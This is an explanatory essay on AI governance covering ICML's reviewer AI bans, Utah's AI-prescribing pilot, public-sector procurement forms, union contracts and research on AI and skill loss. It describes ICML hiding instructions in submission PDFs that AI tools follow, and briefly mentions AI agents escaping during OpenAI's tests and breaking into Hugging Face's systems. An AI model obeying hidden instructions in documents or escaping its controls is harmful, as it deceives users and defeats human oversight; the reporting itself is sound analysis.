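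San José, California, has a fairly typical internal AI policy, summarised in AGORA's *San Jose AI Policy 1.7.12* (2024). The city bans social scoring, emotion analysis and real-time biometric identification, such as recognising faces in live video. Staff must put AI systems through a review and report harmful incidents immediately, and they may face discipline if they break the policy. The city can enforce the bans fairly easily, because there is an invoice when a department buys emotion-analysis software, but it would have much more trouble finding out whether an employee had pasted a resident's letter into a chatbot at home.

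### ICML's two policies

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a large AI conference, had this second kind of problem in 2026. Like ICLR, which had tested AI feedback on reviews, it depends on volunteers who review papers at home, unsupervised. ICML wrote two policies for its reviewers.

| Use of AI by a reviewer | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a concept in the paper | No | Yes |
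| Find related work | No | Yes |
| Polish a review the reviewer has written | No | Yes |
| Summarise the paper | No | No |
| List strengths and weaknesses, or suggest questions for the authors | No | No |
| Write the review | No | No |

Policy A made an exception for AI that reviewers use inadvertently, such as AI built into a search engine or spellchecker. Policy B allowed reviewers to upload papers only to tools that limit how long they keep data and don't train on it.

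The organisers chose two policies because researchers disagreed. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, report two surveys of past reviewers. In the second, about 40% strongly preferred to review under a ban on LLMs and about 30% strongly preferred to be allowed to use them. About half said that, as authors, they would insist on a ban for their own papers. Only 74 of the 500 people contacted replied, so these figures could easily be off by ten percentage points. Around 40% of respondents said they would be hampered, and might stop reviewing, if they couldn't use AI to help with writing.

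ICML let authors either require Policy A, the ban, or allow Policy B. Anyone who required the ban for their own paper had to be willing to review under it. ICML assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had asked for it or said that either policy would do, so everyone who reviewed under the ban had agreed to it.

### How ICML caught reviewers

ICML hid an instruction in the PDF of every submission that human readers wouldn't see but AI tools would. It told the tool to include two particular phrases in the review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair was below one in ten billion, according to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). Someone then read every flagged review, in case the reviewer was only pointing out the hidden text. The organisers estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one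 Policy A review at 1 in 10,000.

| Result under Policy A | Number |
|---|---|
| Reviews flagged | 795, about 1% of all reviews at the conference |
| Reviewers who wrote them | 506 |
| Reviewers flagged in more than half of their reviews | 51 |
| Reviewers whose breach led to a rejected paper | 398 |
| Papers rejected | 497, about 2% of submissions |

Each paper needed a "reciprocal reviewer", one of its authors nominated to review other people's papers in return. If that person broke the ban, ICML rejected the paper without considering it further. ICML first linked the 497 papers to all 506 reviewers, but corrected this on 26 March. Of those reviewers, 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission, so they lost no papers this way. ICML deleted all the flagged reviews, and it removed the 51 heaviest users from the reviewer pool along with everything they had written. The volunteers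 who manage the reviewing then had to look for replacements.

The 1% figure understates how many reviewers broke the ban. The total includes Policy B reviews, so the rate among people who had promised not to use AI must be higher. The trick could catch only reviewers who gave the PDF to an AI tool and copied out what came back. AI tools did not always follow the hidden instruction, although most models did so more than 80% of the time in ICML's tests. The trick was also publicly known for almost the whole reviewing period, and anyone who knew about it could have deleted the phrases.

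### The comparison ICML could make

ICML's rules allowed the organisers to randomly assign some reviewers to Policy A or Policy B. They wanted to correct for any difference between the two groups' scores and to find out which policy led to better results. ICML said it might publish the analysis, but does not appear to have done so by early December 2026.

Such a comparison would improve on earlier evidence. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three conferences to see whether AI-assisted reviews treat AI-assisted papers differently. But nobody randomly assigned the reviewers to use AI, so a busy reviewer's habits could look like an effect of the software.

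ICML's randomisation would only partly solve this, because it could include only reviewers who were happy with either policy and papers whose authors allowed AI. The result wouldn't apply to people with strong views. Hidden AI use in the Policy A group would also make the two policies look more alike than they are. Leaving out the deleted reviews would remove some of the most careless reviewers from one group but keep similar people in the other. The organisers should compare everyone they originally assigned, including the reviewers they caught.

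The *AI reviewing experiment* at NeurIPS, another large AI conference, avoids some of these problems. The conference planned to give consenting reviewers either open-ended use of AI or use with more structured guidance, and to log everything they typed into the AI. Senior reviewers would then judge the reviews without knowing which kind of AI use each reviewer had been given.

### Was it fair to reject the papers?

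ICML punished authors for what one of them had done as a reviewer. The reviewer's co-authors, perhaps including a student who needed the publication to graduate, may have known nothing about it. ICML said it was not judging the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

The penalty was also uneven. One flagged review was enough to get a paper rejected, so a reviewer who broke the rule once could lose as much as one who broke it every time. The 108 others broke the same rule and lost much less. A reviewer under Policy B who had AI write a whole review was also breaking the rules, but ICML acted only on Policy A reviews. Enforcing Policy B would have been hard, since the hidden phrases can't show whether AI wrote a review or only polished it.

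On the other hand, these reviewers had accepted the ban, and the policy had warned them that a breach could cost them their own papers. Deleting their reviews would hardly have punished them, because they had shown that they didn't want to write reviews. Authors also choose which of them will serve as the reciprocal reviewer, so the co-authors had some say in whom they relied on. They could send the paper to another conference, which usually means losing months but not the work itself.

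ICML was right to impose a real penalty, but rejecting a paper over a single review was too hard on the co-authors. ICML could instead have barred the offenders from submitting the following year, which would have given their collaborators time to plan. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* also allows the conference to give offenders' names to other conferences that ask for them, which penalises the offender rather than the co-authors. It is hard to predict whether the rejections will deter anyone. Next year's reviewers will know about the hidden phrases, so a drop in the number caught could mean that fewer people cheat or that more cheaters check the PDF for the phrases first.

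### Rules that ask for disclosure

An organisation can instead allow AI and require people to say when they use it. ICLR did this in 2026, and announced in its response to AI-generated papers and reviews that it would reject papers that had relied heavily on AI without saying so. Under ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, reviewers who use AI to write or edit must also submit the assessment they first wrote themselves and their exchanges with the AI. The policy suggests that they might prefer to skip the AI and submit the original.

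Many people probably still don't disclose their AI use. AI Productivity cites a 2025 survey by the publisher Frontiers in which more than half of researchers admitted using AI in peer review, and a separate analysis that estimated AI use at 21% of reviews for ICLR 2026. Neither number measures rule-breaking, because some of those researchers had permission and ICLR allows AI use that reviewers disclose. But both are far above the 1% that ICML caught, even considering that its Policy A reviewers had volunteered not to use AI.

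All this evidence comes from unpaid academics working alone, and an office or school may be different. A manager can see more of what employees do, but employees may have more to lose by admitting that AI did their work. Before a head of maths writes a rule about using AI to write pupils' reports, she should ask her colleagues anonymously whether they already do it. If most of them do, a ban would mainly lead them to hide it. It might work better to allow AI for wording and ask teachers to keep their own notes on each child, which she could ask to see.

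### Permission in stages

Utah normally requires a licence to practise medicine. On 5 October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which AI prescribes acne treatments to adults. Patients upload photos of their face, and the AI chooses from a list of approved creams and other topical treatments. It doesn't treat severe acne, and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients who aren't improving go to one of the company's clinicians.

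| Stage | Patients | What a doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Approves every prescription before it goes out |
| 2 | About the next 500 | Reviews prescriptions each day, after the AI has issued them |
| 3 | Everyone after that | Checks a sample each week |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the second stage covers 500 patients, so weekly sampling should begin after about the 600th patient.

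The first stage protects those 100 patients well but reveals little about rare errors. If the AI made a serious mistake with 3% of patients, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in the first 100 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

The third stage does the reverse. Suppose the AI issues 200 prescriptions a week, two of them harmful, and a doctor checks 20 at random. The doctor has a 19% chance of finding a harmful prescription in any one week and an 88% chance of finding at least one within ten weeks. Weekly checks can therefore expose a persistent fault, but most of the affected patients will already have received their cream.

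Utah's AI office seems to accept this distinction. In November it published a draft law that defines "meaningful review" as a licensed clinician judging a particular output for a particular patient before it reaches them (Nonalgorithmic, *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement*, 2026). Checking only a sample, checking afterwards, or reviewing with too little time to do it properly doesn't count. Only the first stage of the acne pilot would qualify. Systems that act without such review could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, like Nolla's.

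That agreement is a contract, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets out its terms. Nolla must follow the safety plan it proposed and may not use the permission for any other service. It can't sell patients' data or use its terms of service to escape liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause. According to Nonalgorithmic, if a company breaks such an agreement, the state can reduce the fine or give the company time to fix the problem before imposing a penalty.

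Oversight of the pilot depends heavily on the company. Nolla sends the state monthly reports on how many patients it has served and their outcomes. Its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, is on the team of doctors that oversees the pilot, and told KSL he would like the programme to expand. The state also can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether the system is a medical device that needs federal approval.

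News accounts of the acne pilot describe its stages only by numbers of patients. The stages of another Utah pilot, for routine prescription renewals, also depend on results. According to DevStyler, its AI must agree with doctors on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and 99% of the next 1,000 before monthly sampling begins. This seems a better design, because a system that does badly stays under close review however many patients it has treated. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations, which might not meet those thresholds. The comparison is a little unfair, though, since two good doctors are more likely to disagree about a new prescription than about a renewal.

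A school could phase in permission for AI feedback in the same way. Teachers might approve every comment at first, then check only one in ten once they have checked 200 and corrected the mathematics in no more than two. The rule should also specify when they must return to checking every comment, such as after a new model is introduced or after two wrong comments in a month.

The list in the Utah draft is also useful for internal rules. For each AI tool, a hospital would have to record which version is running, how much the tool does before a clinician decides, which patients it is for, who may act on its output, whom to tell when it fails, and who is legally responsible. A school could answer similar questions about a homework assistant on one page.

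### What public agencies ask suppliers

Companies were reluctant to answer when San José asked how their AI products used data. Other public agencies had the same trouble, and in November 2023 about 50 of them met to form what became the GovAI Coalition, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. A supplier can ignore one city more easily than 50 agencies. The coalition has since grown to more than 3,000 members from at least 900 agencies, according to ArcaMax.

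In March 2024 the GovAI Coalition published two documents that any agency can use when it buys AI. One is a FactSheet, a voluntary form on which the supplier describes the product. The other is a set of standard contract clauses, intended to "give agencies more teeth on AI-specific issues". A supplier that violates a clause is in breach of contract, but one that fills in the FactSheet badly is not, unless the agency has made the answers part of the contract.

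In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people who work for public agencies or supply AI to them. Most suppliers explained what their product was for. But 21 of the 39 FactSheets contained no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. One supplier that did give a number claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which is of little use to a buyer who doesn't know what the test was. Twenty-two FactSheets contained almost no information about training data.

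One reason is that the coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable register. The register helps agencies find products, but it also makes the FactSheet an advertisement. One supplier said it wanted to "maximize the eyeballs". Companies also worry that rivals or lawyers will read what they write. The coalition mainly checks that the forms are complete, so each agency has to judge the answers itself, often without anyone qualified to do it.

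Kuehnert and colleagues worked closely with the coalition and are fairly sympathetic to the FactSheet. They think it works best as the start of a conversation. If a supplier writes that it manages bias through human review, for example, the buyer can ask who does the reviewing. Their study covers the FactSheet and not the contract clauses, so it can't show whether the clauses have changed what suppliers do.

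A buyer can avoid much of the vagueness by testing the product. Before renewing its contract for the homework assistant, the district could give the supplier fifty pieces of old homework with known errors and write the required score into the new contract. The contract could also require the supplier to give notice before changing the model, and allow the district to repeat the test and leave without a fee if the score drops. A single school might not get these terms, but a district with several suppliers competing for its business has a much better chance.

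### What screenwriters negotiated

Staff can also win terms from their employer. The Writers Guild of America, which represents US film and television writers, went on strike for nearly five months in 2023, partly over AI. The agreement that ended the strike allowed the use of AI, but text from an AI system would not count as a writer's work or as source material, so a company couldn't use an AI draft to reduce a writer's credit or pay. A writer could use AI if the company agreed, but the company couldn't make anyone use it. Companies also had to tell writers if any material they handed over came from AI.

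The Guild and the studios did not settle whether studios could use scripts to train AI. The Guild only reserved the right to argue that they couldn't.

The next agreement runs from May 2026 to May 2030, and WGA (2026) reports that 90% of voting members approved it. The WGA's summary says the agreement keeps all the 2023 protections and adds one on AI training. If a company licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system that generates material, the company must notify the Guild in writing, and the Guild can ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers.

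This is a modest gain. Writers will learn about such deals, but the summary mentions no right to refuse one or to receive a share. The duty also applies only when a studio grants a licence, so it doesn't cover an AI company that copies scripts without asking. Still, the Guild has to know about licences before it can bargain over them.

If a studio breaks the agreement, the Guild can take a claim to an independent arbitrator. The 2026 deal refreshed the panel of arbitrators in Los Angeles and provided for five in New York. But somebody has to notice the breach first. A writer may recognise an AI draft by its style, but can't prove where it came from without the studio's records. Studios have a similar problem with writers who use AI without permission.

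Most unions can't stop an industry for five months, but they can ask for similar terms. A teachers' union could ask for notice before a district licenses lesson plans for training a model, and for a promise that no teacher will have to send pupils AI-generated comments that she hasn't had time to read.

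## What can be changed by a team's skills?

A promise that teachers will have time to read AI-generated comments protects pupils only if the teachers can spot a wrong one. A team that uses AI needs three skills. Its members need to get good work from AI, which includes giving clear instructions and knowing which tasks to hand over, and they need to judge the results. They also need to be able to do some of the work without AI, partly because it will sometimes be unavailable and partly because checking work such as algebra is hard for someone who can't do it.

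A team can get worse at working without AI while it gets better at using it, and a manager who looks only at finished work won't notice the decline.

### Output and unaided skill

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, offers a simple way to separate the two. Y is a person's immediate output, such as an essay, a program or a set of marked homework. K₀ is what the person could do without AI before a period of using it, and K₁ is what they can do without it afterwards. The change in skill is:

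ΔK = K₁ − K₀

Y can rise while ΔK is zero or negative, because AI may do the parts of a task that people learn from. Recalling a method or finding one's own mistake makes practice feel harder, but psychologists have found that such effort often makes learning last longer. Fan wants K₁ to include delayed tests and unfamiliar problems, since people can do well right after practice but soon forget what they learned.

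In this invented example, three new maths teachers each look for 20 mistakes hidden in pupils' homework. They mark in different ways for a term, then take a second, equally hard test on new homework.

| How the teacher marks during the term | Found before, without AI (K₀) | Found in a typical 20 during the term (Y) | Found after, without AI (K₁) | ΔK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 10 | 12 | 14 | +4 |
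| Approves comments that AI drafts | 10 | 18 | 11 | +1 |
| Marks by hand, then compares with AI | 10 | 17 | 15 | +5 |

The teacher who approves AI's comments has the best output, and her own skill has improved slightly. But the teacher who marked by hand improved by four mistakes, so the first teacher might have improved by three more if she had marked by hand too. To find the effect of AI, a team has to compare ΔK with what it would have been without AI, and it would need more than three teachers to rule out luck.

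Fan also distinguishes people who have mostly learned a skill from people who are still learning it. The same person can be in both groups, like an experienced programmer learning an unfamiliar tool. AI companies' usage records mostly show skilled work, and they don't show what anyone can do without AI. Fan therefore claims only that these records couldn't show it if AI were eroding skills across the population, not that this is happening.

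### Programmers learning a new tool

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested programmers who were still learning a skill. Anthropic ran the study and recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which they had known about beforehand.

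The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The gap is 17 percentage points, so the AI group's score was about a quarter lower, not "17% lower" as Anthropic describes it. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers need that skill to check what AI writes, so people who let AI do the work while they learn may later be worse at supervising it.

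The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
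| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

People who used AI to understand the code did about as well as those without AI, or better. But they chose to work that way, so they may have been more curious or capable programmers who asked better questions and would have scored well anyway. The groups were also very small, and Engineer's Codex, a programming blog, points out that the highest-scoring group had two people.

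The blog also objects that the quiz left out writing code, which is what AI helps with most, and so favoured the people who had practised without it. This objection is fair if an employer only wants working code, but it matters less if the employer wants people who can tell when the code is wrong. A bigger limit is that the quiz came straight after a single short task, so nobody knows whether the gap would last a month.

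### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, looked at whether people also stop trying. They ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 US adults recruited online. One group practised fraction problems with a GPT-5-based assistant that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems, which people could skip without penalty.

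| Task | Solved without AI: AI group and comparison group | Skipped: AI group and comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% and 74% | 20% and 11% |
| Fractions, after a short pretest | 71% and 77% | 10% and 7% (could be luck) |
| Reading comprehension | 76% and 89% | 8% and 1% |

The first experiment overestimates the effect. The researchers left out people who had solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could meet that threshold by copying answers. When a pretest without AI fixed this problem, the gap in problems solved fell from 17 points to 6.

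In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. People who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group, which had no assistant. People who had the assistant but ignored it solved 89%. Ignoring it is unlikely to have improved their fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. The same kind of difference could explain part of the gap between people who wanted hints and people who wanted answers, so that gap may overstate the benefit of asking for hints.

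Liu and colleagues tested only 10 to 15 minutes of AI use and measured its effects immediately. Participants' pay did not depend on correct answers, so someone who skipped a fraction problem might still persist with a problem at work.

### Two studies of colonoscopy

Evidence about experienced workers comes mainly from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres began using AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but they used it only on some days. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after.

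The doctors may have come to rely on the marks and looked less carefully without them. But the mix of patients also changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, though other differences could still matter. Even with AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than without it a few months earlier. Lost skill alone doesn't easily explain that, because AI should have made up for some of the loss.

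*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before AI and 27.2% after its removal. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% afterwards. But the three less experienced doctors with the lowest rates at the start did few of the later colonoscopies, and the lasting gain disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors. By the period after AI, the less experienced doctors had also had well over a year of extra practice, which could have hidden a small loss of skill.

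The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore be temporary. That would reassure a clinic that gives up AI more than one whose AI breaks down for a morning, because the second clinic's doctors, like the Polish ones, would still be using AI on other days.

### Does training work?

*Use of Gen AI in the Workplace and the Value of Access to Training* (Hashim, Kosar and van der Klaauw, 2026) reports that many workers want AI training and many employers don't offer it. The effect of training is harder to establish, because most trials randomise access to AI rather than training. For example, *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) links larger gains from AI to skill in writing prompts and verifying answers, and recommends short courses. But the trial randomised access to AI,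 so it can't show that a course would teach those skills.

The closest test of training at work involved 515 fast-growing startups. According to Harvard's D^3, a business research institute, every firm got access to advanced models and technical training, and a randomly chosen group also got case studies of how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. Those firms found 44% more uses for AI than the others, completed 12% more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. A few very successful startups can skew average revenue, so the increase in tasks is probably a better guide. The trial suggests that people benefit from learning where to use AI as well as how. It can't show whether the technical training helped, because every firm got it.

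AI can also train people to work without it. Fan describes a trial in which 968 adults practised empathic communication themselves while AI assessed their attempts and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation, enough to move an average person past about five-sixths of the original group.

None of these trials taught people to check AI's work, but two other studies show what such training should cover. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), AI raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the way they responded to citations was a problem.

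| AI's answer | Physicians who took correct advice after being wrong | Physicians who resisted wrong advice after being right |
|---|---|---|
| Without a supporting citation | 34% | 92% |
| With a supporting citation | 77% | 35% |

Physicians seem to have treated a citation as a reason to trust the answer, whether or not the answer was right. Training should therefore have people open the cited source and look for the claim.

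A test of how well people resist misleading AI advice should also include good advice, because someone who rejects everything would get full marks on a test made up only of AI's mistakes. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports that misleading AI lowered non-experts' accuracy on an art task from 51% to 34%, and professionals' accuracy on a skin-diagnosis task from 51% to 44%. In the art task, people who did better against misleading advice tended to do worse when AI was right.

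### Where the findings conflict

*When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reviewed this research in October and found mixed results. The pupils in the Turkish school experiment learned less with an unrestricted tutor, while the US undergraduates studied by Contractor and Reyes learned more with ordinary AI and kept some of the gain for a week. In another trial that Fan cites, students who had used a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than other students on a surprise test 45 days later.

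Workplace studies also conflict on whether people learn from using AI. An AI assistant helped 5,172 customer-support agents resolve 15% more issues an hour, and the agents kept part of that gain when the system went down. In a three-month trial with 133 patent lawyers, AI improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers'. But when they all later did a different task without AI, the benefit was concentrated among the senior lawyers, and the juniors had gained nothing on average. So the people whose work improves most with AI may not be the ones who learn most from it.

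Riva and colleagues think the results depend on the design of the tool, the task and the user. Which part of the work AI takes over may matter a lot. Contractor and Reyes found that students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching, which probably taught them more about the topic. The programmers with AI met fewer errors, and the others may have learned by fixing theirs. Effort also matters. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem with or without AI. Heavy use of AI led to good work however hard people tried, but it led to much better work without AI afterwards only among people who had also kept up their own effort.

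This explanation fits the results, but researchers have mostly observed how people used AI rather than assigning them to use it in particular ways. The review is also selective by design, and most of its studies lasted from minutes to weeks.

### Choices for a team leader

A team can't practise everything by hand. The best tasks to practise are those that someone must be able to do when AI fails and those that people must understand to check AI's work. A maths teacher should still diagnose pupils' mistakes herself, but she can safely let AI lay out worksheets. New teachers need more of this practice than experienced ones. Riva and colleagues propose, as an idea to test, that people who are still learning attempt a task before AI helps them. They warn that elsewhere this rule may only slow people down. The head of maths could ask new teachers to mark the first ten books in each set by hand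 and use AI for the rest.

To train her colleagues to check AI comments, she could give them 20 once a month, five of them wrong. At least one wrong comment should cite a real page of the textbook that doesn't support it. She had already planned to count how many wrong comments teachers catch, and should also count how many correct ones they reject. If Mr Khan catches all five but rejects six of the 15 correct ones, he will waste a lot of time rewriting them. Teachers should see the answers straight away, while they still remember their reasons.

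The test before AI arrives is the most important, because nobody can measure K₀ later. Impressions are not a reliable substitute, since the developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster. She could retest after a term, after a year, and whenever new staff join. A new model may make different mistakes, which is a reason to repeat the checking test.

She should judge the team rather than individual teachers. If a teacher typically finds 70% of 20 hidden mistakes, luck alone will typically change that teacher's score by about 14 percentage points from one test to the next. The average score of six teachers will typically change by about 6 points, so a fall of 12 or more would be worth acting on. Riva and colleagues also advise against using such tests to screen individuals. Teachers who fear for their jobs would have a reason to practise for the test or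 avoid it.

If the team's score falls, the head of maths could bring back one hand-marked set of homework a fortnight and test again at the end of the next term. If nobody needs the lost skill to do the job or to check AI, she can accept the loss.

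## Do many bounded changes add up?

If the head of maths gets everything right, 400 pupils at one school will learn more algebra. Pupils elsewhere will use AI much as before, and the labs will train models at whatever pace they choose. Her work will have a wider effect only if other people copy it, or if enough people make their own changes and those changes work together.

### How a local change spreads

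In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field become so similar. They described three ways a practice passes from one organisation to another.

| Route | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | An organisation that is unsure what to do copies one that seems successful | A school with no AI policy adapts the policy of a well-regarded neighbour |
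| Professional norms | People with similar training carry the same standards from job to job | A teacher who learned to check AI comments at one school expects to do so at the next |
| Pressure | A funder, regulator or customer that the organisation depends on asks for the practice | A district buys only homework assistants that begin with hints |

All three routes can spread a practice that doesn't work. DiMaggio and Powell argued that organisations often adopt a practice because it makes them look respectable, whether or not it improves their results. The GovAI Coalition's FactSheet may be an example. Hundreds of public agencies joined the coalition, but more than half of the completed FactSheets that Kuehnert and colleagues examined contained no performance results. If the head of maths shares her homework rule, she should also share her paper test, so that other schools can check whether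 the rule helps their pupils.

The total effect of copying depends on how many others each adopter brings in. Suppose each school that takes up the rule leads an average of r more schools to do so. If r is below 1, her school eventually accounts for:

total schools = 1 + r + r² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

The total is two schools when r is 0.5 and five when r is 0.8. Raising r from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the total to ten, so an afternoon spent writing a clear one-page guide could be worth more than another term of improving the rule. If r is 1 or more, the rule keeps spreading until no willing schools are left. She should count only schools that wouldn't have done the same thing anyway, which is hard to judge when many teachers have the same idea at once.

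### Where old safeguards came from

According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), large systems of control usually start this small. The paper defines control as identifiable people or institutions being able to notice a serious problem, dispute the decision and limit what happens while there is still time, and having to answer for failing to do so. The abstract's shorter definition also requires the power to reverse the decision. The longer one allows for irreversible decisions, which must be controlled beforehand.

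They ask any organisation that builds or uses advanced AI to name the person who can stop it, the date the arrangement began, a number that someone else could measure, and a way of stopping it that someone has used or tested. An honest "we have never tested it" is also acceptable. A school could answer in two sentences: "Mr Khan has been able to switch off the AI feedback since September, and teachers have rejected 14 comments. He switched it off for a day in October to check that he could."

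The paper's appendix lists fifty older safeguards, from the football referee to the cord that lets any worker on a Toyota production line stop the factory. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that almost all began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. If so, that would be encouraging for the head of maths, but the list doesn't establish it, because they tagged each safeguard with the principle it illustrates and did not record who started it or how. A few plainly began in another way, such as the 1987 treaty that let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's missile sites, which needed both countries. Many others are laws, which a parliament can pass alone and make binding on everybody in the country.

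Selection bias is also a problem, because people remember the safeguards that spread and forget the ones that didn't. In this invented example, most of the surviving rules began with one party acting alone, even though rules that begin that way are less likely to survive.

| How the rule began | Rules tried | Rules that spread | Share that spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| One party alone | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
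| Several parties together | 100 | 10 | 10% |

Anyone who looked only at the 50 successes would find that 80% of them began with one party. Rosenbacke and colleagues included some notorious failures, such as Enron's auditor, but these were failures of safeguards that had already spread. They say that they chose the examples to illustrate principles and that the list doesn't establish whether any mechanism works. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions. A better test would follow every AI policy that schools adopted in a particular year, including those that nobody copied.

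The list is more useful as a guide to which rules one organisation can usefully adopt alone. Quarantine protects a port even if no other port adopts it, and Toyota's cord improves Toyota's cars. A school's homework rules benefit its pupils whatever other schools do. By contrast, a lab that halts its own training gives up progress while its rivals carry on.

### Can local rules reach the most capable models?

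Some of the most serious risks arise before anyone outside a lab can use a model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems escaped during OpenAI's own tests, so no customer's policy could have stopped them from getting out.

Deployers have some influence over the labs because the labs need their money. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that if hospitals, governments and investment funds refuse to deal with a lab that can't say who could stop its systems, the lab will work out an answer. They concede that this works only if buyers ask the question and act on the answers. Otherwise the first lab to improve its oversight pays for the improvement and gains nothing. A single school has almost no such influence, though a national health service might have a lot.

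Even determined buyers may get better governance but not slower development. For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask labs only to publish who decides what, how long they take to build each model, and how long independent reviewers take to check it. A lab could do all of that without slowing down. Binding limits on training would disadvantage whichever lab accepted them first, so the paper suggests that they take effect only after a set number of labs have signed.

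Local defences can also limit the damage when a lab fails. Hugging Face, for example, locked out the remaining agents the day after the breach (Mollick, 2026, *Agency and Agents*). But such defences help only if the damage is small enough to contain, so people who mainly fear what happens inside the labs still have reason to prefer Wiblin's political campaign.

### Do small fixes weaken support for larger ones?

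A local success could do harm if it persuades people that the problem is under control. *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) reports six experiments on a similar worry, one of them with people involved in policymaking. Some participants considered only a carbon tax. Others could also consider a nudge, which steers people without banning any option or raising its price. This nudge would give households green electricity unless they opted out.

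People supported the tax less when they also considered the nudge, even though the tax would cut emissions far more. Hagmann and colleagues think the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem without much cost. The effect disappeared when the researchers played down the economic cost of the tax and told people how little the nudge would achieve, though people still supported the nudge.

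An i-frame policy tries to change how individuals behave within the existing system, while an s-frame policy changes the system through laws, taxes or institutions. In *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022), Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, who also worked on the carbon tax experiments, argue more broadly that behavioural scientists, themselves included, have put too much work into i-frame policies and got modest results. Companies that want to avoid regulation have encouraged this focus on individuals. BP, for example, helped to popularise the idea of a personal carbon footprint. An AI company could similarly pay for lessons in responsible chatbot use while lobbying against rules for chatbots.

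By contrast, in experiments for *Moderating spillover* (2021), Sparkman, Attari and Weber found that a focus on personal behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy and sometimes increased it. This may be because people who have changed their own habits come to see themselves as caring about the issue. Both groups of researchers measured support for climate policies, so it is hard to know how far either result applies to AI. Voters may worry about paying a carbon tax themselves but would probably expect labs to pay for stricter safety testing, so a cheap local fix might be less tempting as a substitute.

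Chater and Loewenstein's distinction also doesn't fit every bounded change. Telling pupils to use AI responsibly is an i-frame policy, but no longer counting homework towards grades changes a small system and affects every pupil in the year group, including those who ignore advice.

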